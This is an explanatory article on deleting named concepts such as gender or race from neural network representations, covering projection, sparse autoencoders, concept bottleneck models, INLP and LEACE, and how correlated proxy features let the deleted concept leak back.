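# Deleting named features from AI models: leakage through correlated concepts

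## What does it mean to delete a named feature?

Feature deletion edits a machine-learning model, usually a neural network, so that it stops representing or using a particular concept. An engineer finds the part of the model's internal state that corresponds to the concept, such as a person's gender or a tube visible in a chest X-ray, and sets that part to zero or a neutral value. The model needs no retraining, and the edit is often a single line of arithmetic at one layer. How much the edit achieves depends on how the model stores the concept and on what "deleted" means.

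### Representations, directions and probes

Each layer of a neural network turns what it receives into a new list of numbers. The list a layer computes for one input is that input's representation, X. If the list has d numbers, X is a point in d-dimensional space. Nobody assigns meanings to the individual numbers beforehand, and single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

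Researchers therefore look for concepts along directions, which are fixed combinations of all the numbers. If gender lies along a direction w, biographies of women sit further along w, on average, than biographies of men, or the other way round. The projection of X onto w measures how far along w a given biography is. Barez and colleagues treat this picture as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, but some concepts spread over curved or interacting structures instead. Even when one direction controls a concept, the model may also represent that concept elsewhere.

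To find out whether a representation X carries a concept, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept from X while the model itself stays fixed. A linear probe uses a weighted sum of the numbers in X. A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained linear probes on BERT, an early language model from Google. One probe predicted named-entity labels, which mark whether a word is part of the name of a person, place or organisation. It scored 93.5%, while always guessing the most common label scores 86.1%.

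AUROC, a measure common in medical work, avoids this problem. It is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. A classifier whose scores are unrelated to the concept gets 0.5 no matter how rare the concept is, and one that ranks perfectly gets 1.

### Three places where features get names

The oldest method starts from labelled examples. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, took the average representation of texts about one demographic group, subtracted the average for the other group, and used the rescaled difference as the "race" or "gender" direction. The weights of a trained linear probe also define a direction. Deletion is then a projection, which subtracts from X whatever lies along w:

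X′ = X − (X·w / ‖w‖²) w

Suppose w = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and X = (2, 1). The projection X·w is 2, so X′ = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The new vector has no component along w, and a probe that reads only that direction gets zero for every input.

Setting a feature to zero can disrupt a model. If men's biographies average 5 along the gender direction and women's average 7, later layers have never received a 0. Karvonen and Marks found that plain zeroing left some models, including Gemma-3, unable to give valid answers, so they moved every projection to the midpoint between the two groups instead. Both operations are forms of ablation, which means setting a feature to zero, fixing it at a constant or projecting it out.

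Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find features without labels. An SAE is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rewrite a model's representations as sums of a few features from a large dictionary. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for SAEs, give the standard form:

h = ReLU(W_E X + b_E)

X̂ = W_D h + b_D

The encoder (the first line) computes how active each feature is, using ReLU to set negative values to zero. The decoder (the second line) multiplies each feature's activity by that feature's direction and adds the results. Training minimises ‖X − X̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁. The first term penalises inaccurate copies and the second penalises activity, so that most features stay at zero for any given input. The reconstruction error, X − X̂, is the part of the representation that the features do not account for.

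The dictionary is overcomplete, meaning it has more features than the representation has dimensions. For example, a representation with two numbers might have a dictionary of three features, pointing along (1, 0), (0, 1) and roughly (0.7, 0.7). The vector (1.4, 1.4) is either 1.4 of the first feature plus 1.4 of the second, or 2 of the third. The penalty on activity favours using the third alone, because the total activity is 2 rather than 2.8. Setting the first feature to zero then changes nothing, because it is already inactive, even though the vector extends 1.4 units along that feature's direction. Real dictionaries are far larger. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with up to about 65,000 features on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, with between 20 and 1,000 features active at a time.

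An SAE feature starts with an index number and gets its name later. A language model may generate a description from passages on which the feature is active, or researchers may pick the features whose average activity differs most between examples with and without a concept. To delete feature j, researchers set h_j to zero before decoding, which removes only that feature's contribution from X̂.

In a concept bottleneck model (CBM), people name the concepts before the model is trained. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) resized one layer of a network to have one unit per concept and trained each unit to match human annotations. The first half of the network predicts the concepts from the input, and the second half computes the answer from those predictions alone. One of their models graded the severity of knee arthritis from X-rays using ten clinical concepts,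 such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Another identified 200 bird species using 112 attributes, such as wing colour.

A user edits a CBM by overwriting a unit. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an imaging artefact can change the value of the bone spur unit, and the second half of the network recomputes the grade. When Koh and colleagues replaced just two predicted concepts per X-ray with the true values, the typical grading error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. Deleting a concept means overwriting its unit with a fixed value. In one example from *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), setting a wrongly active concept's entry to zero corrects the prediction.

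Deleting a named feature changes the model's estimate of a concept, not anything in the world, and the edit is only as good as the match between the unit and the concept. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) reviews evidence that units often carry more information than their labels describe, which is called bottleneck leakage. Some designs also add a side channel, a set of unlabelled units that lets information bypass the named ones.

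### A recurring example: Bias in Bios

Much of the research on deleting gender uses one dataset, *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019). It contains 397,340 English biographies from a public archive of web pages, covering 28 occupations. Each biography begins with a sentence like "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse". That sentence supplies the task label Y, the occupation, which a classifier has to predict from the rest of the text. The pronouns supply the concept Z, gender, in a binary form that the authors acknowledge is a simplification.

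Gender and occupation are correlated in this data. Women make up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set. A simple classifier that used only which words occur in a biography correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones, so women made up 11.6% of the surgeons it correctly identified. Occupation alone predicts gender with 62% accuracy, according to *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024). Always guessing the more common gender is 53.7% accurate in the version of the data used in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026).

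De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the text. They then built a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each of 21 occupations, so that occupation could not help predict gender, and trained new classifiers to predict it. These reached 65.5% and 68.2% accuracy, where chance is 50%. The words that most consistently predicted gender included "women", "husband" and "mother". So many other words correlate with gender that the researchers judged it infeasible to delete them all. Deleting a feature is an attempt to remove this kind of information inside the model, rather than from the text before a model processes it.

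### What "removed" can mean

Removing a concept from a model can mean that no probe can recover it, that the model no longer uses it, or that the behaviour tied to it is gone, and each meaning needs its own test.

To test whether a deleted feature can be recovered, researchers train a new probe on the edited representations. The result applies only to the kind of probe they use. Some methods achieve linear guardedness, meaning that no linear probe can recover the feature, but He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that nonlinear probes may still succeed. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* therefore tests several kinds. On the Bias in Bios dataset, after an erasure designed to resist nonlinear probes, three kinds of probe predicted gender with 54.3% to 56.8% accuracy, close to the 53.7% from guessing, while accuracy on occupation stayed between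 73% and 75%. Even a good result shows only what a classifier can read from the representations. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) reports lower linear readability after erasure but notes that this does not establish an "absence of semantic information"; the experiment generated no text from the edited model.

Testing whether a model uses a feature requires running the rest of the model. Elazar and colleagues removed grammatical properties from BERT's representations and measured how well it still predicted words. They repeatedly trained a linear probe, projected out the directions it had found and trained another, until no probe did noticeably better than guessing. A probe was 85.1% accurate at telling whether a word began a phrase, against 59.3% for guessing. Removing that information barely changed word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.00% to 94.21%. Removing coarse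 parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) cut it from 94.12% to 61.92%. BERT's last layer carried both properties, but only part of speech seems to have mattered for predicting words.

Either result of this test can mislead. A drop in performance may come from the amount of material removed, so the experimenters also removed an equal number of random directions. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment for grammatical dependencies, such as which word is the subject of a verb. The original procedure used 779 projections and reduced word prediction accuracy to 8.7%, but 779 random projections reduced it further, to 4.7%. A method that needs only 41 projections, taken from the average representation of each class, reduced accuracy to 79.5%, compared with 94.0% for random ones. BERT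 does appear to use dependencies, but far less than the original drop suggested. The absence of a drop is also weaker evidence than it looks, because, as Barez and colleagues note, a redundant copy of the information or another pathway through the model may keep performance up.

The three claims are linked in principle, because if no function could recover gender from a representation, later layers could not use gender either. But researchers test a few kinds of probe, and later layers may compute functions that those probes cannot.

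An experiment on Bias in Bios shows that a model's biased behaviour can mostly disappear while the gender information that produced it remains. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, trained a language model, RoBERTa, to predict occupations, first on the original biographies and then on a subset with equal numbers of men and women in every occupation. They changed the training data rather than deleting a feature, but the same three questions apply. They measured biased behaviour as the correlation between how common women are in an occupation and how well the classifier does on women in it. This correlation fell from 0.76 to 0.32 with the balanced data. Gender, however, remained about as easy to extract from the representations as before (3.57 against 4.12 on their scale, not a statistically significant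 change). When they retrained only the final classification layer, the correlation rose back to 0.70.

The same experiment also showed the reverse. Training on biographies without names and gendered words made gender much harder to extract but left the classifier nearly as biased as before. The extractability score fell to 1.70, the lowest of any model tested, while the correlation fell only from 0.76 to 0.70.

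Research on how models forget makes a similar distinction. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes further training as suppressing behaviour quickly while representations drift slowly. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) calls a concept "seemingly deleted" when its feature no longer activates after training on a new task, and "decodable" when a classifier can still predict it from the representation. It calls a concept "lost" only if it neither reappears nor remains predictable.

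### Why people delete features

Which claim matters depends on the purpose, and for fairness it is usually the claim about use or behaviour. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced a widely used erasure method, starts from the requirement that protected attributes such as gender should not causally affect predictions. Karvonen and Marks applied their edit to language models that screen job candidates. When the prompt included realistic details about the employer, the models' interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, in favour of Black and female candidates, despite instructions not to discriminate. After the edit, the gap was typically under 1% and always below 2.5%.

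Deleting a feature for privacy requires making the information unreadable. Hospitals increasingly share representations of medical images instead of the images. He and colleagues study a case in which a hospital releases representations of chest X-rays so that others can detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The same representations can reveal whether a patient has a chest tube, and therefore has had an invasive treatment. A participating site could train a probe on its own patients' records and apply it to everyone else's. This probe is the attack, so patients aren't protected even if the original model behaves well.

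Other deletions are meant to remove spurious cues, which predict the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. Koh and colleagues built a deliberately extreme case by pasting each bird species onto its own type of background, then reshuffling the backgrounds for the test. A standard network misidentified 62.7% of the birds. Karvonen and colleagues test SAEs on a milder case, adapted from a method called SHIFT. They start with a classifier that has learned to rely on gender as well as profession, and check whether zeroing a few features restores its accuracy on profession alone.

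In safety work, deleting features is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. *SAEBench* includes a test in which researchers find the features that are active on hazardous biology texts but seldom on ordinary encyclopedia articles, and force them to negative values whenever they activate. The model should then fail exam questions on the hazardous material but still pass those on other subjects. Because the test measures behaviour, a model could pass it while still containing the knowledge, much as a retrained final layer could still recover gender from RoBERTa.

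## Why can other features stand in for a deleted one?

If a table of people has columns for gender, height, first name and occupation, deleting the gender column leaves three columns that each carry some information about gender. Ablation likewise removes one feature from a model but leaves whatever information the other features carry about the concept Z. Any feature, or combination of features, that carries information about Z is a proxy for it.

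### How weak proxies add up

One proxy may reveal little about a deleted concept, but several combined can reveal much more. Suppose a concept divides people into two equal groups, and one proxy predicts a person's group correctly 70% of the time. With three such proxies whose errors are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time. This is the chance that all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) plus the chance that exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441). With five proxies the majority is right 84% of the time, and with eleven, 92%.

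This calculation assumes that the proxies are independent given the concept, meaning that among people in the same group, whether one proxy matches has no bearing on whether another does. Eleven copies of one proxy would still give only 70%. Real features usually fall between independence and duplication, but there are often thousands of them. *Classification*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the example of web browsing. A visit to pinterest.com is only slightly more likely to come from a woman, but a long browsing history contains many such clues, and together they can identify gender fairly accurately.

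If the later layers stay fixed, each proxy keeps the influence it already had, but a model trained after the deletion can give the proxies new weight. Suppose a scoring model used to subtract 10 points from everyone in one group, and its replacement subtracts 10 points from everyone whom a majority vote of three proxies places in that group. Then 78% of the group lose the points, but so do 22% of everyone else, so the average gap between the groups is 5.7 points instead of 10.

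| Proxies | Majority vote correct | Average gap, if it was 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 4.0 |
| 3 | 78% | 5.7 |
| 5 | 84% | 6.7 |
| 11 | 92% | 8.4 |

A model trained for accuracy would usually put less weight on an unreliable guess at someone's group than on the true group, so the real gap would tend to be smaller. But when there are many features, according to *Classification*, a retrained classifier infers the deleted attribute from the others and ends up essentially equivalent to the original.

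### Fairness through unawareness

Researchers who study discrimination ran into this problem before anyone tried to delete concepts from neural networks. A lender that wants to avoid racial discrimination can leave race out of its data, an approach known as fairness through unawareness. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) lists discrimination through "redundant encodings", where other data repeats information about group membership, among the practices that a definition of fairness should rule out. The paper's main example is a credit card company that used a tracking network to decide which cards to show visitors to its website. The network estimated each visitor's income and recorded things like where she shopped and whether she rented children's videos. The company could steer minority customers towards worse offers without storing their race.

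A deleted feature can be redundantly encoded in a single other feature, such as the name on a résumé, or in a combination of features, such as a browsing history. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives these redundant encodings as the reason unawareness (deleting the feature) fails, and notes that developers often respond by removing the proxies too. This is difficult when there are many proxies, as the scrubbed biographies in *Bias in Bios* showed.

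Classifiers could still predict gender from those biographies better than chance, even in a sample where gender was unrelated to occupation. De-Arteaga and colleagues also trained new occupation classifiers on the scrubbed text. These were about as accurate as those trained on the original text, and the gap between how often they correctly classified men and women in the same occupation shrank. But the gap still tracked each occupation's share of women. The correlation between the two fell only from 0.85 to 0.74 in the simplest classifier and from 0.82 to 0.74 in a neural network.

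The neural network also shows how a model can shift to a substitute. It gives each word in a biography an attention weight, which is a rough guide to how much the word contributes to the prediction. The network trained on scrubbed text gave the word "women" more weight, in every occupation, than the one trained on the full text. When the researchers ran both networks on biographies with the pronouns left in, the one trained on scrubbed text also gave "she" much more weight, even though the word never appeared in its training text. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute this to the word vectors the network started from, which already encoded how "she" relates to other words.

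### Anonymised résumés

Recent studies of hiring have found the same problem in language models, which can guess a candidate's gender without special training. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) generated 100 résumés without names for jobs in Singapore, then added lines about languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies to suggest one of four ethnicities and one of two genders. They asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash to guess both from the text and measured its success with the F1 score, which combines the share of a group's members that the model finds with the share of its guesses for that group that are right. A perfect score is 1.

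For gender, the score was 0.47 both with no added lines and with languages alone. It rose to 0.77 when activities were added, to 0.86 with volunteering and to 0.98 with hobbies. For ethnicity, the score was 0.13 with no added lines and about 0.97 with the languages line alone. The experiment never removed that line while leaving the others in place, so it doesn't show whether deleting it would hide ethnicity. Some of the other lines, such as volunteering at a mosque, look like good substitutes. The researchers deliberately chose recognisable stereotypes, so ordinary résumés probably reveal less.

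The added lines also affected hiring decisions. Across 18 models, résumés with Chinese and Caucasian markers generally ranked highest and those with Malay and Indian markers lowest. In a separate test, the résumé versions differed only in the language listed, and none of the jobs explicitly required a language. The Chinese version won most often in all four models tested.

In a German experiment, the language models created the proxies themselves. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, gave several models 30 real but anonymous job-seeker profiles and asked them to write a résumé for each under 40 different names, keeping the qualifications the same. The researchers then removed the names and personal details and replaced gendered job titles with neutral forms, turning *Beraterin* (female consultant) into *Berater*, for example. A simple classifier that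 used word frequencies could still reliably distinguish résumés written under male names from those written under female ones. The clues were differences in how the models chose between neutral words of equivalent meaning for men and women. Traces of ethnicity, which the researchers varied by using German and Turkish names, were comparatively weak.

A proxy in the text may influence a model through the same internal feature that an engineer would delete. Karvonen and Marks added a college alumni group to anonymised résumés, naming either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a predominantly white one, such as Georgetown. A college can also signal prestige or region, so a difference in treatment would not prove that the models were responding to race. But when the researchers removed the models' race direction, which they had calculated from separate synthetic texts, the bias fell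 significantly. Deleting the internal feature therefore blocked much of this proxy's effect, but it would not block a proxy that affects the decision by another route.

### Race in medical images

Some proxies have no name. Radiologists generally believe they cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained standard neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On held-out images and images from hospitals not in the training data, the networks reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays and 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans. They reached 0.81 for mammograms.

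The researchers then tested possible proxies for race. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55. Diagnoses reached at most 0.61, as did breast density combined with age. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65, while the image models exceeded 0.95. A developer who deleted every plausible correlate of race would therefore have removed only a small part of the information.

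Removing any one part of the image also did not stop networks from predicting race. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, divided chest X-rays into a grid of nine squares. Blacking out any one square left the AUROC at 0.90 or 0.91. Training on a single square gave an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.88, depending on the square. Networks also predicted race from images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

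A network can learn information about a patient's race even when it isn't trained to predict it. Banerjee and colleagues trained a network to detect disease, froze it, and replaced its final layer with a new one trained to predict race. The new layer's AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on the racial group. This shows that race could be predicted from the network's representations, but it doesn't show that the network used race to detect disease.

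The finding does not extend to every kind of medical image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports on networks trained on echocardiograms, ultrasound videos of the heart. The networks predicted age and sex accurately, including at other hospitals. They predicted race less accurately, and those predictions did not transfer well between institutions. Their success at predicting race seemed to come from known differences between the patient groups. Removing those known proxies might do much to prevent networks from predicting race from echocardiograms, but it would do little for chest X-rays.

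### Proxies that belong to the task

Researchers may need to keep some features even when they know those features are proxies. In *Bias in vital signs?*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) predicted race from heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation. They matched 844 Black and 844 white intensive care patients on age, gender, diagnosis and severity of illness. The differences between the groups were small. For example, a typical heart rate was 87 for Black patients and 84 for white patients. Together, the four signs still predicted race with an AUROC of 0.74.

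Some of this information came from the measuring device. Pulse oximeters estimate oxygen saturation through the skin, and skin colour can affect the reading. Using these readings with heart and breathing rates gave an AUROC of 0.72, which fell to 0.60 when the researchers replaced the readings with oxygen measurements from a line in an artery. A pulse oximeter reading therefore contains some information about the patient's skin colour as well as information a doctor needs.

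*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) separates these two roles. A resolving variable is one that the protected attribute influences but that people accept as a fair basis for the decision. A proxy, in this paper's narrower sense, stands in for the attribute without that justification. In the survey *State of the Art in Fair ML* (2018), playing the mobile game Candy Crush is a proxy if a model uses it only because it helps to guess someone's sex. Many features are harder to classify. As Tan and colleagues acknowledge, membership of a robotics club suggests both that a candidate is male and that he has technical interests. The remaining gender clues in the biographies could likewise come from how men and women describe themselves, or from their different specialisms within an occupation.

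It is impossible to determine from correlations which role a feature plays. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) proves this by constructing two situations that produce identical data. Let Z be a person's group, coded +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let Y be whether they repay a loan, also coded +1 or −1.

- In the first situation, the language spoken at home, L, equals Z exactly. Repayment depends on the group, so that Y = Z for 88% of people. Financial activity, F, equals Y plus random noise, and is related to the group only through Y. The most accurate score is L + F, which adds points for belonging to the favoured group.
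- In the second, income, I, differs between the groups, and the chance of repayment depends on income alone. The most accurate score is simply I.

The first score looks like discrimination by group and the second like ordinary lending. But no statistical test on group, repayment and score can distinguish the two situations, because the distributions were chosen so that these three occur together in exactly the same proportions in both. Seeing the features doesn't help either, because I can equal L + F in data that contain I, L and F. Distinguishing the situations requires knowing what causes what and judging which causes are acceptable.

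If that knowledge is available, access to the deleted attribute can allow a more precise correction. Suppose a test result equals aZ + bE, where Z is the deleted attribute and E is years of training, which the employer accepts as a fair criterion even though it differs between groups. A model that has Z can subtract aZ and keep bE. A model whose only input is the test result must either use both parts or ignore the result. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* makes the broader point that a model without access to the protected attribute cannot, in general, remove the unacceptable influence without also losing the acceptable one.

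### When removing the explicit marker is enough

Deleting a protected attribute, such as sex or race, can still reduce disparities between groups. Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, trained pairs of models with and without a protected attribute on two US census datasets and one Swiss employment dataset. Leaving the attribute out reduced the difference between groups in the rate of favourable predictions by 15% to 80%, and never lowered accuracy by more than 1%.

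The improvement can be large because of how some models use the attribute. Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions, adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability along an S-shaped curve. A weight on sex shifts every woman's total by the same amount. A shift of 0.75 raises a probability of 90% to 95%, but it raises 50% to 68%, and the decision usually changes at 50%. In one example, a model predicted from education and sex whether New Yorkers earned at least $50,000. Men needed an associate's degree to get a positive prediction, and women needed a master's. Removing sex from the model lowered its accuracy from 70.0% to 69.9%, and the same education threshold then applied to everyone.

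Höltgen and Oliver also used the Swiss data to reconstruct a proposed Austrian system for allocating job training. The original system lowered women's scores, and its defenders argued that this reflected women's real chances in the labour market. Removing gender narrowed the gap between men and women but did not close it. In a logistic regression, the gap fell from 0.7 to 0.2 percentage points and the AUROC stayed at 0.680. In a more flexible model based on decision trees, the gap fell from 4.4 to 1.6 points and the AUROC from 0.700 to 0.697.

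Removing only the marker can therefore be enough when the aim is to narrow a gap without giving up much, especially when the marker was adding a penalty that the other features reproduce only in part. It is a poor way to keep the attribute secret unless the data has few proxies, because each remaining proxy can help reveal it. Some studies use a small set of features chosen to be roughly independent of one another, and *Classification* notes that these may contain no good substitute for the deleted attribute. A developer can check by training a classifier to predict the attribute from the remaining features. The chapter also warns that successful removal can do harm. If race correlates with the underlying causes of how patients respond to a drug, forcing prescriptions to be unrelated to race can leave some patients with the wrong treatment.

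## Can a concept still be read after its direction is removed?

An influential early attempt to remove a concept by projecting out its direction used word embeddings, which give each word a fixed vector so that words with similar uses lie close together.

### Debiasing word embeddings

Differences between word vectors capture relationships, so the vector for "man" minus the vector for "woman" is close to "king" minus "queen". In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied an embedding trained on Google News articles. They found that "man" minus "woman" was also close to "computer programmer" minus "homemaker". They generated 150 analogies of the form "she is to x as he is to y" and showed each to ten crowd workers. For 29 of them, such as nurse and surgeon, at least five workers saw a gender stereotype.

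The researchers calculated a gender direction, g, from ten word pairs such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father". The differences between the paired words' vectors were not parallel, partly because some words have other meanings, so the researchers used the direction that explained the most variation among those differences. To edit the embedding, they first removed the component along g from the vector of every word that ought to be neutral and rescaled the result to length 1. They then adjusted gendered pairs, such as "grandmother" and "grandfather", so that the two words differed only along g and lay equally far on either side of zero. Afterwards, "babysit" was exactly as close to "grandmother" as to "grandfather".

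This guarantee covers how neutral words relate to gendered ones, but not how neutral words relate to each other. Bolukbasi and colleagues called this second kind of association indirect bias. In the original embedding, "receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and the gender direction accounted for 67% of its similarity to "softball".

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested how much gender information remained in word embeddings after the gender direction was removed. They labelled words as male or female by their position along that direction in the original embedding, then tried to recover the labels from the edited one. A clustering algorithm that wasn't given the labels sorted the 1,000 most strongly gendered words into two groups, which matched the labels for 92.5% of words, compared with 99.9% before the edit. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000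 words and tested on 4,000 others was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 98.3% before the edit and 50% for guessing.

The edit made "nurse" equally distant from "he" and "she" but left it near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Removing one of 300 dimensions leaves most pairs of words about as similar as before, so words that clustered by gender still do. The labels came from the deleted dimension, so the classifier was recovering it from the other 299. The classifier was tested on the most strongly gendered words, and the labels of more typical words may be harder to recover.

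Gonen and Goldberg also tested an embedding trained to concentrate gender in the last number of each vector, so that users could drop that number. The classifier did even better there, at 96.5%.

### Removing directions until a linear probe fails

If removing one direction is not enough, an obvious response is to remove more. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative null-space projection (INLP), which Elazar and colleagues used on BERT. Each round trains a linear classifier to predict Z, then projects X onto the classifier's null space, the set of vectors that its weights map to zero. After the projection, that classifier gives every input the same score. The rounds end when a new classifier does no better than guessing.

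Each new classifier can use only what the earlier projections left, so its direction is perpendicular to all the previous ones. Together, the projections are therefore equivalent to a single one. When Z has two values, each round removes one dimension.

Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of INLP on a different word embedding, using 7,500 male-leaning, 7,500 female-leaning and 7,500 neutral words. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-leaning from female-leaning words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network with one hidden layer still scored 85.0%. The researchers expected this because INLP trains only linear classifiers, so it cannot find information that those classifiers cannot use.

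Even for linear probes, so many rounds may be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) replaced INLP's 35 rounds with a single projection along the difference between the groups' average vectors. This protected about as well against linear probes and changed fewer of each word's nearest neighbours. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues used the same method when they repeated the BERT experiment.

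### Why equal averages stop a linear probe

*LEACE* proves that a representation is linearly guarded, meaning that no linear probe beats a constant guess, if and only if every group has the same average representation.

A linear probe's average output for a group equals its output for the group's average representation. Probes usually train on a convex loss, which means that replacing each member's output with the group's average output never increases the total loss. If the groups have the same average representation, this replacement gives everyone the same output, so some constant guess does at least as well as the probe. Conversely, if the averages differ, a probe can reduce its loss by giving a little weight to the direction between them.

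"Beats" here refers to the loss, and the result does not always hold for accuracy. Suppose group A has the values 1, 1, 1 and −3 along some direction, and group B has −1, −1, −1 and 3. Both groups average zero. The rule "positive means A" is right 75% of the time. But logistic regression, a common linear probe, gives this direction no weight, because the penalty for the two large errors cancels the gain from the six correct answers. A linear probe trained directly for accuracy could still use the direction.

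### Making the smallest edit

Many edits can make the averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the representations least, as measured by the mean squared distance between old and new:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − E[X])

Read from the right, the formula first subtracts the average, E[X], from x. The matrix W then "whitens" the data, rescaling it so that every direction has the same variance and no two directions are correlated. P keeps only the part in directions correlated with Z. W⁺ reverses the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from the original x.

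An example from *LEACE* shows why whitening helps. Let X₁ and Z each be +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, and let X₂ = X₁ + Z. The two groups have the same average X₁, but their average X₂ is 1 when Z = 1 and −1 when Z = −1. The best orthogonal projection sets X₂ to zero, while LEACE replaces X₂ with X₁:

| Original (X₁, X₂) | Z | Orthogonal edit | Squared change | LEACE edit | Squared change |
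|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | (1, 0) | 4 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | −1 | (1, 0) | 0 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| (−1, 0) | 1 | (−1, 0) | 0 | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| (−1, −2) | −1 | (−1, 0) | 4 | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| Mean | | | 2 | | 1 |

X₁ contains no information about Z, but it equals the part of X₂ that is not Z. LEACE computes X₂ − X₁, which equals Z, and subtracts it from X₂. The projection is oblique because it measures the concept along one direction, (−1, 1), and makes the change along another, (0, 1). An orthogonal projection has to measure and subtract along the same direction, so here it also removes the part of X₂ that came from X₁.

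Both edits erase Z completely in this example because everything left depends on X₁ alone, but real representations are rarely this simple. In tests on BERT's representations of biographies from Bias in Bios, LEACE removed a single dimension, which reduced a linear probe's accuracy on gender to chance and lowered accuracy on occupation only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

### What linear guardedness leaves open

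Groups can have equal averages and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose half of group A has the value −1 along some direction and the other half has +1, while everyone in group B has 0. Both groups average zero, so a linear probe learns nothing. A probe that squares the value gets 1 for everyone in A and 0 for everyone in B.

A later layer of the model can make a concept readable again after its direction is removed. Many layers use ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals the distance of x from zero. If examples with and without the concept still differ in that distance, one ordinary layer could turn the difference into a feature that a linear probe can read. Whether a particular model does so depends on its weights.

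Even a linear classifier can reveal a removed concept, Z, if it has more than two classes. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) shows that when Z and the task label Y both have two values, a classifier's predicted labels can leak only a limited amount about Z. This limit can fail with more labels, contrary to what earlier researchers had assumed. The paper's counterexample has four classes, one for each quadrant of a plane. For example, points at (±1, ±1) could have Z = 1 if their two signs match and Z = −1 if they don't. The two Z groups have the same average, so Z is linearly guarded. But a four-way classifier can find a point's quadrant by computing one linear score per quadrant and choosing the highest, and the quadrant reveals Z. The leak comes from choosing the highest score, which is not a linear operation. The occupation classifiers trained on Bias in Bios choose among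 28 labels in this way, although the counterexample does not show how much they leak in practice.

Equal averages across a whole dataset also do not guarantee equal averages within part of it. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that gender may be linearly guarded across all the biographies but still readable among those of nurses. In their fairness experiments, they therefore trained each round's classifier on biographies from one randomly chosen occupation.

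This may help explain a result in *LEACE*. Erasing gender reduced the typical gap between how often a classifier correctly identified men's and women's occupations, from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier on the edited representations raised its accuracy slightly, from 77.3% to 78.1%, but the gap grew back to 0.158. Linear guardedness prevented a linear probe from reading gender, but a newly trained linear classifier could still treat men and women differently.

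One way to deal with later layers is to erase the concept at each of them, which *LEACE* calls concept scrubbing. The method starts at the first layer and fits each edit to representations that already reflect the earlier edits, because an edit at one layer changes the input to all later ones. Scrubbing parts of speech from LLaMA 7B, a language model from Meta, increased its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. The model evidently relied on information that linear probes can read. But scrubbing edits only the input to each layer, and the nonlinear steps inside the layer can still use whatever the linear edit missed.

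### Erasing what nonlinear probes can read

One way to extend linear erasure is to add derived quantities, such as squares and products, to the representation and then erase the concept from this larger set. Kernel methods do this without listing the quantities. They use a function called a kernel, which measures how similar two representations are. But according to *LEACE*, earlier researchers found that an eraser built with one kernel protects poorly against probes that use another.

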